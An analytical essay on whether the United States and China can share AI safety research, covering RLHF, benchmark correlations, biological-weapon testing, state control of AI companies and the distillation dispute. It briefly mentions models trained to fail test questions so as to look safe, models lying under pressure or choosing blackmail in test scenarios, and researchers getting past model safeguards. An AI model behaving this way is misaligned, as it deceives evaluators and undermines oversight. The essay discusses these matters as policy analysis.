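Defences against the theft of model weights are closer to automatic braking, since a full explanation would describe the data centre and its weak points. So are tools that look for signs of deception inside a model, because one made for an American model might need a lot of adjustment before it worked on a Chinese one, and the people adjusting it would want access to the Chinese model's weights. Safety tests fall in between. Advice to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is easy to share, but the best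 test questions and the tricks for getting a model to answer them could help an attacker. Knight and Singer draw roughly this line when they propose discussing how to run tests while keeping methods of attack secret.

AI safety methods may be easier to share than Ding's cases suggest, because much of the know-how is in software. A laboratory can publish a working program that carries out a complicated safety method, which nobody could have done with a tamper-proof PAL. A rival can run the program without meeting the people who wrote it, and can check the code for backdoors, though it may miss a well-hidden one.

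If simple methods are the easiest to share, it also makes sense to share early. Washington told Moscow about PALs while they were still basic switches, and by the time China asked, the best ones were part of the warhead. AI safety methods may become similarly tied to particular models and chips. But unlike PALs, which do not make a bomb more powerful, some AI safety methods also make AI more capable, so a government has a reason to keep even simple ones to itself.

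## Can AI safety research be shared without making the rival's models stronger?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the standard example of a safety method that also made AI more useful. Researchers developed it because earlier models often failed to do what users wanted. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next word, so it might answer a question with a list of similar questions. In RLHF, people first write sample answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

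OpenAI's researchers tested RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a full-size model trained with RLHF to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

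OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later that year. Researchers disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Some think training on well-written sample conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that the chat format and easy access mattered more. Even so, if Washington had taught RLHF to Chinese developers in 2021 as a safety measure, it would also have helped them build a better product.

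### Three ways to help a rival

Safety research can also make a model more capable, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call a capability externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They think this depends largely on the goal researchers choose. People prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them on tasks like programming also rewards general ability. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by reporting honestly what it believes, or by judging better how sure it should be. Learning more facts clearly makes it more capable, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

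Safety research can also help a rival deploy its models sooner, even if they become no more capable. A navy probably won't install an AI system that it doesn't trust to tell a fishing boat from a warship, but it may do so once a new method fixes the problem. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, compares this to giving a driver better seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage faster and more dangerous driving. American officials had a similar worry that Pakistan, if given PALs, might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness because it had better control over their launch.

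The third way sharing can help a rival is by revealing the developer's own weak points. To explain how it protects a model, a developer usually has to describe the attacks that got through. If some of those attacks still work, the rival learns how to break into the developer's current models.

It is hard to tell in advance which research will help a rival. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, is meant partly to show whether a model is safe to use. But RAND notes that a few discoveries in this field have inspired more efficient model designs. Those designs are no safer, and they are especially useful to developers short of computing power, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

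### Four risks and four areas of research

The fullest attempt to sort safety research by how safely rivals can share it is the April 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers. They consider four risks:

- Cooperation could advance the global frontier of AI, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure requires knowing where that infrastructure is weak.
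- It could give a partner openings to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software.

Sharing research can bring both countries closer to dangerous AI without reducing the leader's advantage, as would happen if a discovery improved everyone's models equally. It can also shrink the lead without making the most advanced models any stronger, if the country that is behind learns something the leader already knew.

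They then judge four areas of research. Verification covers ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how they behave.

| | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
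|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because confirming a claim about a model does not improve the model. Partners can also agree beforehand on what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspections can still lead to spying or sabotage, which makes verification riskier than protocols.

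Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The main danger is that a country or company will push for standards that favour its own products. Shared computers, by contrast, can be used to train dangerous models as well as to run safety experiments, although partners who use the same machines are more likely to notice such training. Sharing evaluations can also strengthen a rival's models, because evaluations often depend on elicitation, or getting the best performance out of a model. For example, testers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products.

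These ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls preliminary, and other experts might rate the same work differently. Each rating also covers a wide range of work. For example, testing a model for biased language and testing whether it can help someone make nerve gas are both evaluations, but only the second requires secret knowledge.

The choice of areas matters more than the exact ratings. None of the four is mainly about training models to behave better, so the table can't be used to decide whether rivals should share methods like RLHF, which are the most likely to also make a rival's models more capable. The paper also does not weigh the benefits of cooperation. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new to either side. They can still be useful, since two governments need the same definition of an incident before they can warn each other about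 one, but nobody will learn from them how to fix an unsafe model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, draws on this work. It recommends cooperation on certain verification mechanisms, risk management standards, and risk evaluations, because some advances in these areas bring little competitive advantage. The recommendation doesn't cover all work in these areas, and this limit is especially important for evaluations.

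### Whether safety and capability rise together

To measure how closely safety and capability are connected, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* whether tests of AI safety measured anything other than general ability. If they did not, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that captured the most variation between models, about 71% of it. Each model's value on that combination became its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings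 are in the same order, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
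| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike regardless of age, sex or race | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get past its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety tests largely measured capability. MT-Bench rewards answers that people like, which is close to what RLHF trains for, so its high correlation is consistent with the account of RLHF. But the more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks. They were also more likely to flatter users and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

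These figures do not show which research rivals can safely share. More capable models may do well on ETHICS simply because they understand the questions better, which does not mean that teaching a model ethics would improve its mathematics. A government deciding whether to share a method needs to know how the method changes a particular model. If resistance to jailbreaks rises from 60% to 80% and the model's scores in mathematics and programming stay the same, the capability externality is probably small. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both safety and capabilities before and after applying a method. Their example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those a model was trained on. They found that researchers could improve it without much effect on general ability.

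Later studies have supported part of the 2024 result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, although some of the correlations were negative. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Tests that used another AI model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings even when they were meant to measure different things, so some of the correlations may come from how researchers built the tests.

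Studies of how models behave under pressure find a weaker link between safety and capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model will state something it believes to be false when it has a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.599 between computing power and honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found almost no relationship between general ability and safety, with a correlation of about 0.10.

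*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two general-knowledge exams. Exam scores correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Models with higher scores tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. Among models with similar exam scores, safety also differed by company. This doesn't prove that some companies have better safety methods, but if they do, others could perhaps learn those methods without making their own models more capable.

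Safety benchmarks are still weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that only 38% tied their definition of safety to an established framework, regulation or social standard. Most also tested a single exchange with a model rather than the longer interactions people have with it in practice. The evidence so far suggests that good behaviour is easier to separate from capability than knowledge about good behaviour is, but nobody has measured how most of the methods governments might want to exchange affect capability.

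### Whether to pay the price

In January 2025, RAND advised the United States to talk to China about AI safety but to avoid technical subjects. It suggested comparing frameworks for managing risk, thresholds at which a model's behaviour becomes a serious concern, and experience in running a safety institute. The United States could learn from China on some of these subjects. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system might work. RAND also wanted talks to begin early, because it inferred from the history of PALs that experts who already knew one another would cooperate more easily later.

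The case for sharing more starts from a point RAND accepts, that an unsafe Chinese model could also harm Americans. Suppose an accident with such a model would do 100 points of harm to the United States and has a 5% chance of happening. A safety method that cuts the chance to 3% reduces the expected harm by 2 points. If the method also makes Chinese models more capable, and Washington counts this capability externality as 1 point of harm, it should still share the method. Governments routinely accept such tradeoffs to reduce a danger.

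Sharing a safety method can increase the total risk if it leads China to use AI more often. If the method halves the risk of each use but China then uses its models three times as often, the total risk rises from 5% to about 7.5%. This is a reason to begin with methods that mainly prevent accidents that are already possible, such as a way to shut down a system that is copying itself to other computers. Sharing methods that persuade a general to trust AI with a new job requires more caution.

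### What secrecy protects

China also has many skilled researchers who will probably discover most of these methods on their own. RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. That argument has some force when the whole American lead is only a matter of months. But sharing a method sooner would also shorten the period in which Chinese models lacked its protection, so delay has a downside for Americans too.

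Much AI safety research is already public. Anyone in Beijing could read OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF, and Desai and colleagues released the answers and scores of all 53 models they tested. Ideas also travel in the other direction. In 2015 Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published a design called deep residual networks, which, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, greatly advanced AI research everywhere. American and Chinese scientists still write safety papers together, and a rule against official cooperation would not by itself stop them.

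Official secrecy therefore does very little to protect published methods. It can protect unpublished results, the ratings and other data that companies collect for training, and some tacit knowledge. It can also protect descriptions of attacks that still work, and what weapons scientists know about the dangers that models might increase. These last two are poor candidates for sharing even when they don't affect what a model can do.

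### An exchange of biological tests

Suppose American and Chinese officials agree to compare how they test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. What each side learns depends on how much detail they exchange.

The United States and China could start by sharing how to design experiments. In an uplift study, one group of novices attempts a harmless laboratory task with a model and the internet, and another group attempts it with the internet alone. If 30 out of 100 succeed with the model and 20 out of 100 without it, the difference could easily be chance. A government that had already run such a study could tell the other that reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 290 people in each group. Both governments would get better tests without learning anything about pathogens or how to train a stronger model.

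If the two governments compare which abilities they test for, each learns what the other fears. A list of the pathogens that most worry American officials may show where American defences are weak, and a Chinese list would be just as revealing. Each government might also search the other's list for signs of a weapons programme, so one that had such a programme would have strong reason to leave pathogens off its list. The Soviet Union concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak while its health agreement with the United States was in force.

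The test questions and their correct answers are more dangerous to share. A weapons scientist might learn from the combined answers how to get past a difficult step. Either country could also use the other's questions to train a model to be better at this work, or to fail those particular questions and so look safe. Both uses would make the questions much less valuable as a test.

Sharing elicitation techniques comes closest to directly strengthening a rival's models. Testers use these techniques to find out the most a model can do: they try different prompts, give it software tools and train it to stop refusing. Chinese testers who learned the American techniques could also use them to improve their own models' performance on other tasks, and might learn how to defeat the safeguards on American models. American testers would learn the same kinds of things from the Chinese, but China would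 gain more if the American techniques are better.

Test results may be the most useful thing to exchange. If American testers found that a model anyone can download gives novices real help with weapons, a warning would let both governments watch for misuse and press developers not to publish another like it. But weapons scientists in either country would also learn from the warning which model to use.

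The governments could get some of the benefit without showing each other the questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. In principle, American officials could load their questions into such an environment, Chinese officials could load a model, and both would see only the final score, not the questions or the model's weights. However, the Chinese would have to trust that the questions were good, and the Americans would need a way to check that the model was the one China used.

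Some of this testing needs no agreement. The WMDP questions are public, and Ren and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of dangerous biology rose closely with its general ability, so either government could roughly predict how the other's models would score. It is much harder to predict whether a model can enable a novice to do the laboratory work, so the design of uplift studies, which test this, may be both the safest thing to exchange and one of the more useful.

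## Does it matter that companies, not governments, build AI?

Two governments that wanted to test each other's models for biological dangers would first have to involve the companies that own the models. Kissinger and Allison counted private leadership among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The argument has four steps:

1. A government can promise only what it controls.
2. In the Cold War, governments owned or directed the laboratories, reactors and vaccine programmes that cooperation depended on.
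3. Companies own frontier AI.
4. So a government's promise about AI is worth less than a Cold War promise was.

The first step is true if control includes the power to make and enforce laws. Governments don't own their citizens' cars, yet they have banned leaded petrol. A promise about AI therefore depends on whether a government can make companies comply and find out when they don't.

### Private owners in the Cold War

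The second step fits the Soviet Union, where the state owned nearly everything. In the United States, private organisations did much of the work. The March of Dimes, a charity, paid for much of the research behind both polio vaccines. North American Rockwell built the Apollo spacecraft that docked with Soyuz, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia, the laboratory that developed permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. But the US government was the customer for the spacecraft and the locks, so it did direct that work.

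Nuclear power is a better counterexample. In 1986, when private utilities owned most American reactors, the United States signed the convention on early notification, promising to report accidents even at plants it did not own. It could make that promise because operators needed a federal licence and already had to tell the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency.

In the ozone case, companies at first fought the limits they later accepted. DuPont had sold CFCs since the 1930s and made about a quarter of the world's supply. After chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone, DuPont disputed the science, but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then cut back the research when regulation began to seem unlikely. In September 1986 it publicly supported international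 limits. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, weeks after its chairman had told American senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

The evidence had become much stronger by then. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in March 1988 an expert panel found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. But DuPont also had commercial reasons. A lawsuit by environmentalists had pushed the Environmental Protection Agency towards a decision on CFCs, and a treaty would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue. The substitutes would sell for several times the price, and few companies could make them. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

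The United States then met its commitment through ordinary law. The agency gave each American producer a quota based on its 1986 output, and Congress taxed CFCs from 1990. Russia, where the state had owned the factories, missed its 1996 deadline and kept making CFCs until 2000. Economic collapse explains most of the delay, but state ownership did not guarantee compliance.

### What AI companies have at stake

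The third step is correct, and the sums are enormous. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The Apollo programme cost very roughly $300 billion in today's money. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's total consists of purchases and leases it has agreed to but not yet paid for. The total also leaves out another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

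Chinese developers spend less, but most of them are companies too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, which announced the $53 billion investment plan in 2025, is listed in New York.

DuPont could stop making CFCs and remain a chemical company. Anthropic sells little besides access to its models, and there is no substitute product for frontier models. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate its spending commitments equal 13 years of revenue. It needs fast growth to pay for them, so a long pause could ruin it.

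AI companies may share one of DuPont's motives, which is that a company expecting limits at home will want its foreign competitors to face them too. Several heads of American AI companies already support slower development, but they have little reason to expect a law soon. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. DuPont's interest in substitutes faded when the threat of regulation did, and AI companies' interest in slowing down could fade too.

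### What Washington can compel

No federal law requires an American company to get a licence before releasing an AI model, or to let officials test it. The closest measure is an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The legal website Just Security points out that a licensing system would have needed authority from Congress, through an existing or new law.

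Ten days later the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, after researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, even one of its own employees in the United States, could use them. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos, and on 30 June the department withdrew the whole directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

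Such letters are common in the chip trade with China, but the legal basis for this one was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 stating that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Washington could evidently get a frontier model switched off at very short notice, but it is much less certain that the courts would let it keep one off for years, as a treaty might require.

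The government can also pressure a company that it has no clear right to command. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the 1950 Defense Production Act because Anthropic would not let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein writes that the law's reach depends on exactly what the government demands (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026). In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

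Other companies have mostly gone along. People at leading laboratories told reporters that they were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps" (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, but objected that this should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). On 3 December company leaders and the administration's AI task force set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one for hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

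The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the testing framework voluntary "in name only". American companies may have to comply in practice, but an informal system is a poor basis for an international commitment. The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, so Chinese officials cannot read what it requires of American companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it allows companies to share models with foreign governments, which joint testing would require. A later president could also drop the framework without asking Congress.

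Incident reporting rules for AI are even weaker. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury. New York has a similar law, but some members of Congress want to override such state laws, at least temporarily. By contrast, a nuclear reactor operator has an hour to report to a federal regulator. If the US promised to warn China promptly about AI incidents, it would currently depend largely on companies voluntarily reporting them to the federal government.

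### What Beijing can compel

Chinese law requires more of companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2025 national standard calls for these services to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. The government also lists technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 it added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok, which gave it a say in any sale of the app.

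| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing before release** | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Compulsory for many public services, mainly to find forbidden content |
| **Licensing** | None in law, though companies have sought informal approval | Registration before launch, which works much like a licence |
| **Incident reports** | State laws, such as California's | Compulsory for serious cybersecurity incidents |
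| **Export limits** | Broad powers over chips, disputed powers over the use of models | Permission needed for listed technologies |

The Chinese rules do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so the company could train and use a dangerous model internally without an assessment. The rules also deal mainly with what a chatbot tells people, and much less with whether a system could escape its operators' control.

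Beijing has other means of control, though. Private companies must allow Communist Party branches, and state funds hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. An American company in the same position would have gone to court, perhaps successfully, but Chinese executives have much less hope of overturning such a decision that way.

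A government that can order its companies to comply with an agreement can also order them to cheat secretly, so China's control over its companies does not necessarily make its promises more reliable than American ones. The Soviet government had complete control over Compound 19 and used it to make anthrax weapons, in violation of a treaty it had signed. In the United States, leaks and lawsuits make an order to cheat harder to hide.

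Beijing's control is also less complete than its formal powers suggest. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which China had promised to stop making, were rising again. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, where small factories had apparently gone back to using the gas to make insulating foam. Emissions fell after the government cracked down. The government could enforce its promise, but only after foreigners had noticed the violation. Foreigners would find it harder to notice an AI model trained in secret, because it emits nothing that a monitoring station could detect.

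For the fourth step, the kind of promise matters more than who owns the models. Washington can promise, without a new law, to pass on the warnings it receives, though a statute on incident reports would make that promise much stronger. A promise to stop companies from training larger models would be worth little without an act of Congress.

### The distillation dispute

Private ownership also gives companies grievances that their governments can take up. The most serious grievance is over distillation, which here means training Chinese models on American models' answers. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model made by Alibaba. This example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026),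 which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

Distillation is legal and common everywhere, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones. In early 2026 both companies complained of large-scale distillation by Chinese firms. The White House took up the complaint in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported, and the State Department told diplomats to raise it with other governments. In July American officials pressed Chinese regulators about it in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitment.

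On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models. Their advisory lists which models each company used and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes. The agencies added that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Their complaint therefore concerns the Chinese state as well as the companies.

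China's commerce ministry answered the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a normal technique and accused Washington of double standards, saying American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers do build products on Chinese open models. But this is not quite the same as distilling American models, because Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best weights private.

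Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official called it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, data and model design. The Chinese documents show Beijing encouraging distillation in general to make AI cheaper for factories, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

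The dispute makes safety cooperation harder because testing a model for dangerous abilities involves sending it thousands of difficult questions and keeping the answers, which is also how distillation starts. A joint test with 5,000 questions would produce about as many answers as the Shanghai team used. An American company that agreed to such a test would have to trust that nobody would train on the answers, or let the Chinese testers see only the scores.

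Soviet enterprises barely competed with American ones for customers, so few Cold War exchanges had to survive a dispute like the current one over distillation. But accusations of stolen warhead designs ended cooperation between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories in 1999. The distillation dispute has done less damage so far. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but in the same statement it repeated that China was willing to discuss AI risks with Washington. That month the two governments also agreed on a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

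### Could the companies cooperate directly?

Companies might do some of this work without waiting for their governments. In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear plant operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Members report accidents and near misses to one another and send teams of engineers to inspect each other's plants. The reports stay confidential, so a manager can admit a problem without telling the public or a regulator.

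The operators had a strong common interest in preventing accidents, since an accident at any plant could turn voters against all of them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Italy then closed its reactors, although their designs were quite different from the Soviet one. Sharing safety knowledge also did very little to weaken the operators' competitive position, because a power station in Ukraine was not competing for customers in Ohio. Many members, including the Soviet ones, were state bodies, so WANO is only partly an example of private cooperation.

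AI companies in one country have a similar common interest. In June 2026 a reported weakness in Anthropic's models led to government restrictions, and OpenAI had to limit its release two weeks later. It is less clear that an accident in China would hurt American companies. It might make people everywhere afraid of AI, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power, or send customers to American models. AI companies will share less than reactor operators did if they expect to profit from a rival's accident.

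They would also face legal limits:

- Competition law in both countries restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. If three companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, prosecutors could treat it as a cartel. Sharing a method for stopping a runaway system would be much safer, and an American law of 1993 reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures can face.
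- Trade secret law makes engineers cautious about what they tell people from other companies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.
- American export controls generally exempt published information. A company can post a safety paper online for anyone in Beijing to read, but may need a licence to explain the unpublished details in a private workshop. If the reasoning in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic stands, even letting a Chinese engineer use a model could count as an export.

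Z.ai shows how these limits combine. In May 2024, the company, then called Zhipu, signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2025 the US government put it on a trade blacklist, and in September 2026 it was among the six companies accused of distillation. American companies can still read its safety papers and publish their own, but a WANO-style visit to its laboratory would require lawyers and probably permission from both governments. The governments could make such visits easier by exempting a defined list of safety subjects from competition and export rules. This would take much less political effort than a treaty.

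### Two dozen laboratories

Some people see the companies as an opportunity because there are so few of them. In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay on the University of California San Diego's China Focus blog, Charlie Andrade counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in the two countries. He argues that American trade policy towards China failed because it had to reach tens of thousands of exporters, who rerouted their goods through places like Vietnam and Mexico. If the two governments wanted outside audits of large training runs, he writes, they would be dealing with about twenty laboratories "whose chief executives can be summoned by name".

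The ozone case supports him. Only five American companies made CFCs, so the Environmental Protection Agency could set quotas for them instead of regulating millions of refrigerator owners. Having few producers also makes reporting easier, because officials know whom to ask.

But a few very large companies may be harder to govern than many small ones. They can afford excellent lobbyists, and each knows that its refusal could sink an agreement. Andrade also describes all the laboratories as closely tied to the state, but that doesn't fit Anthropic well after its fight with the Pentagon. He expects that a rule negotiated now "will bind", although no American law would make it binding. The technical standards he recommends, from a joint international committee, are voluntary unless governments write them into law, so companies can ignore them even though, as he says, they can't reroute their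 goods around them.

Andrade himself thinks the opportunity will not last, because Chinese laboratories are selling access to their models across Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and developers keep publishing the weights of powerful models. Open models small enough for a home computer are at most about a year behind the frontier, so an agreement among two dozen companies could govern a new ability for only about that long before many other people had it. That might be long enough to warn hospitals and power companies and repair the worst software flaws, but only if the AI companies had promised to report the ability as soon as they found it.

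## Can rivals cooperate before they agree on how dangerous AI is?

How much a government asks of its AI companies depends partly on how dangerous it thinks their models are. Smallpox was clearly dangerous, since millions of people caught it every year and doctors could count the dead. After Chernobyl, Swedish instruments picked up the fallout within two days. Some AI harms, such as fraud and computer break-ins, can also be counted, but the harms that might justify limits on development, such as a pandemic started with a model's help or a system that nobody can shut down, are still forecasts.

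States also cooperated on Cold War dangers whose size was uncertain, so the contrast with AI is easy to overstate. The radiation from Chernobyl was easy to measure, but estimates of how many people it will eventually kill range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. States adopted the two nuclear conventions within five months of the accident without settling the number. The treaties on acid rain and ozone also came before the science was complete.

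### What the acid rain and ozone treaties postponed

By the late 1970s nearly all scientists agreed that sulphur pollution crossed borders, but they still argued about how much damage it did. Britain's state electricity board, whose power stations were among Europe's largest sources of sulphur, doubted that British smoke was killing Scandinavian fish. A Norwegian geologist, Ivan Rosenqvist, thought changes in farming and forestry explained much of the acid in the lakes.

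The 1979 convention left that argument open. Governments had only to accept that the pollution might do harm and to "endeavour to limit" it. A footnote stated that the convention contained no rule on liability for damage, so Britain could sign without admitting that its pollution had killed trout in Norway.

Governments agreed to numerical targets only after more of them felt threatened. West Germany switched from opposing cuts to supporting them in 1982, after its foresters reported that trees there were dying. The treaty requiring a 30% cut in sulphur followed in 1985, although Britain and the United States stayed out. The Soviet Union joined, helped by wording that let a country cut the sulphur it sent abroad instead of its total emissions. The treaty was useful, although the forecast that helped produce it was at least partly wrong. The widespread forest death that Germans feared never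 came, perhaps partly because of the cuts.

In the ozone case, governments again started with a convention, signed in Vienna in 1985, that committed them to little more than research. By 1987 most atmospheric chemists accepted that CFCs released chlorine high in the atmosphere and that chlorine destroyed ozone, but they disagreed about why so much ozone vanished over Antarctica each spring. Some blamed chlorine, others unusual winds or solar activity, and no computer model had predicted anything like it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the diplomats had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions. They relied instead on models that predicted gradual losses over decades.

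While governments were meeting in Montreal, research aircraft based in southern Chile were collecting the decisive evidence. Inside the ozone hole, ozone fell sharply where levels of a chlorine compound rose. The scientists announced their first results two weeks after governments signed the protocol. Members had put off deciding how far to cut CFCs eventually, but had promised to review the science in 1990 and at least every four years after that. In June 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

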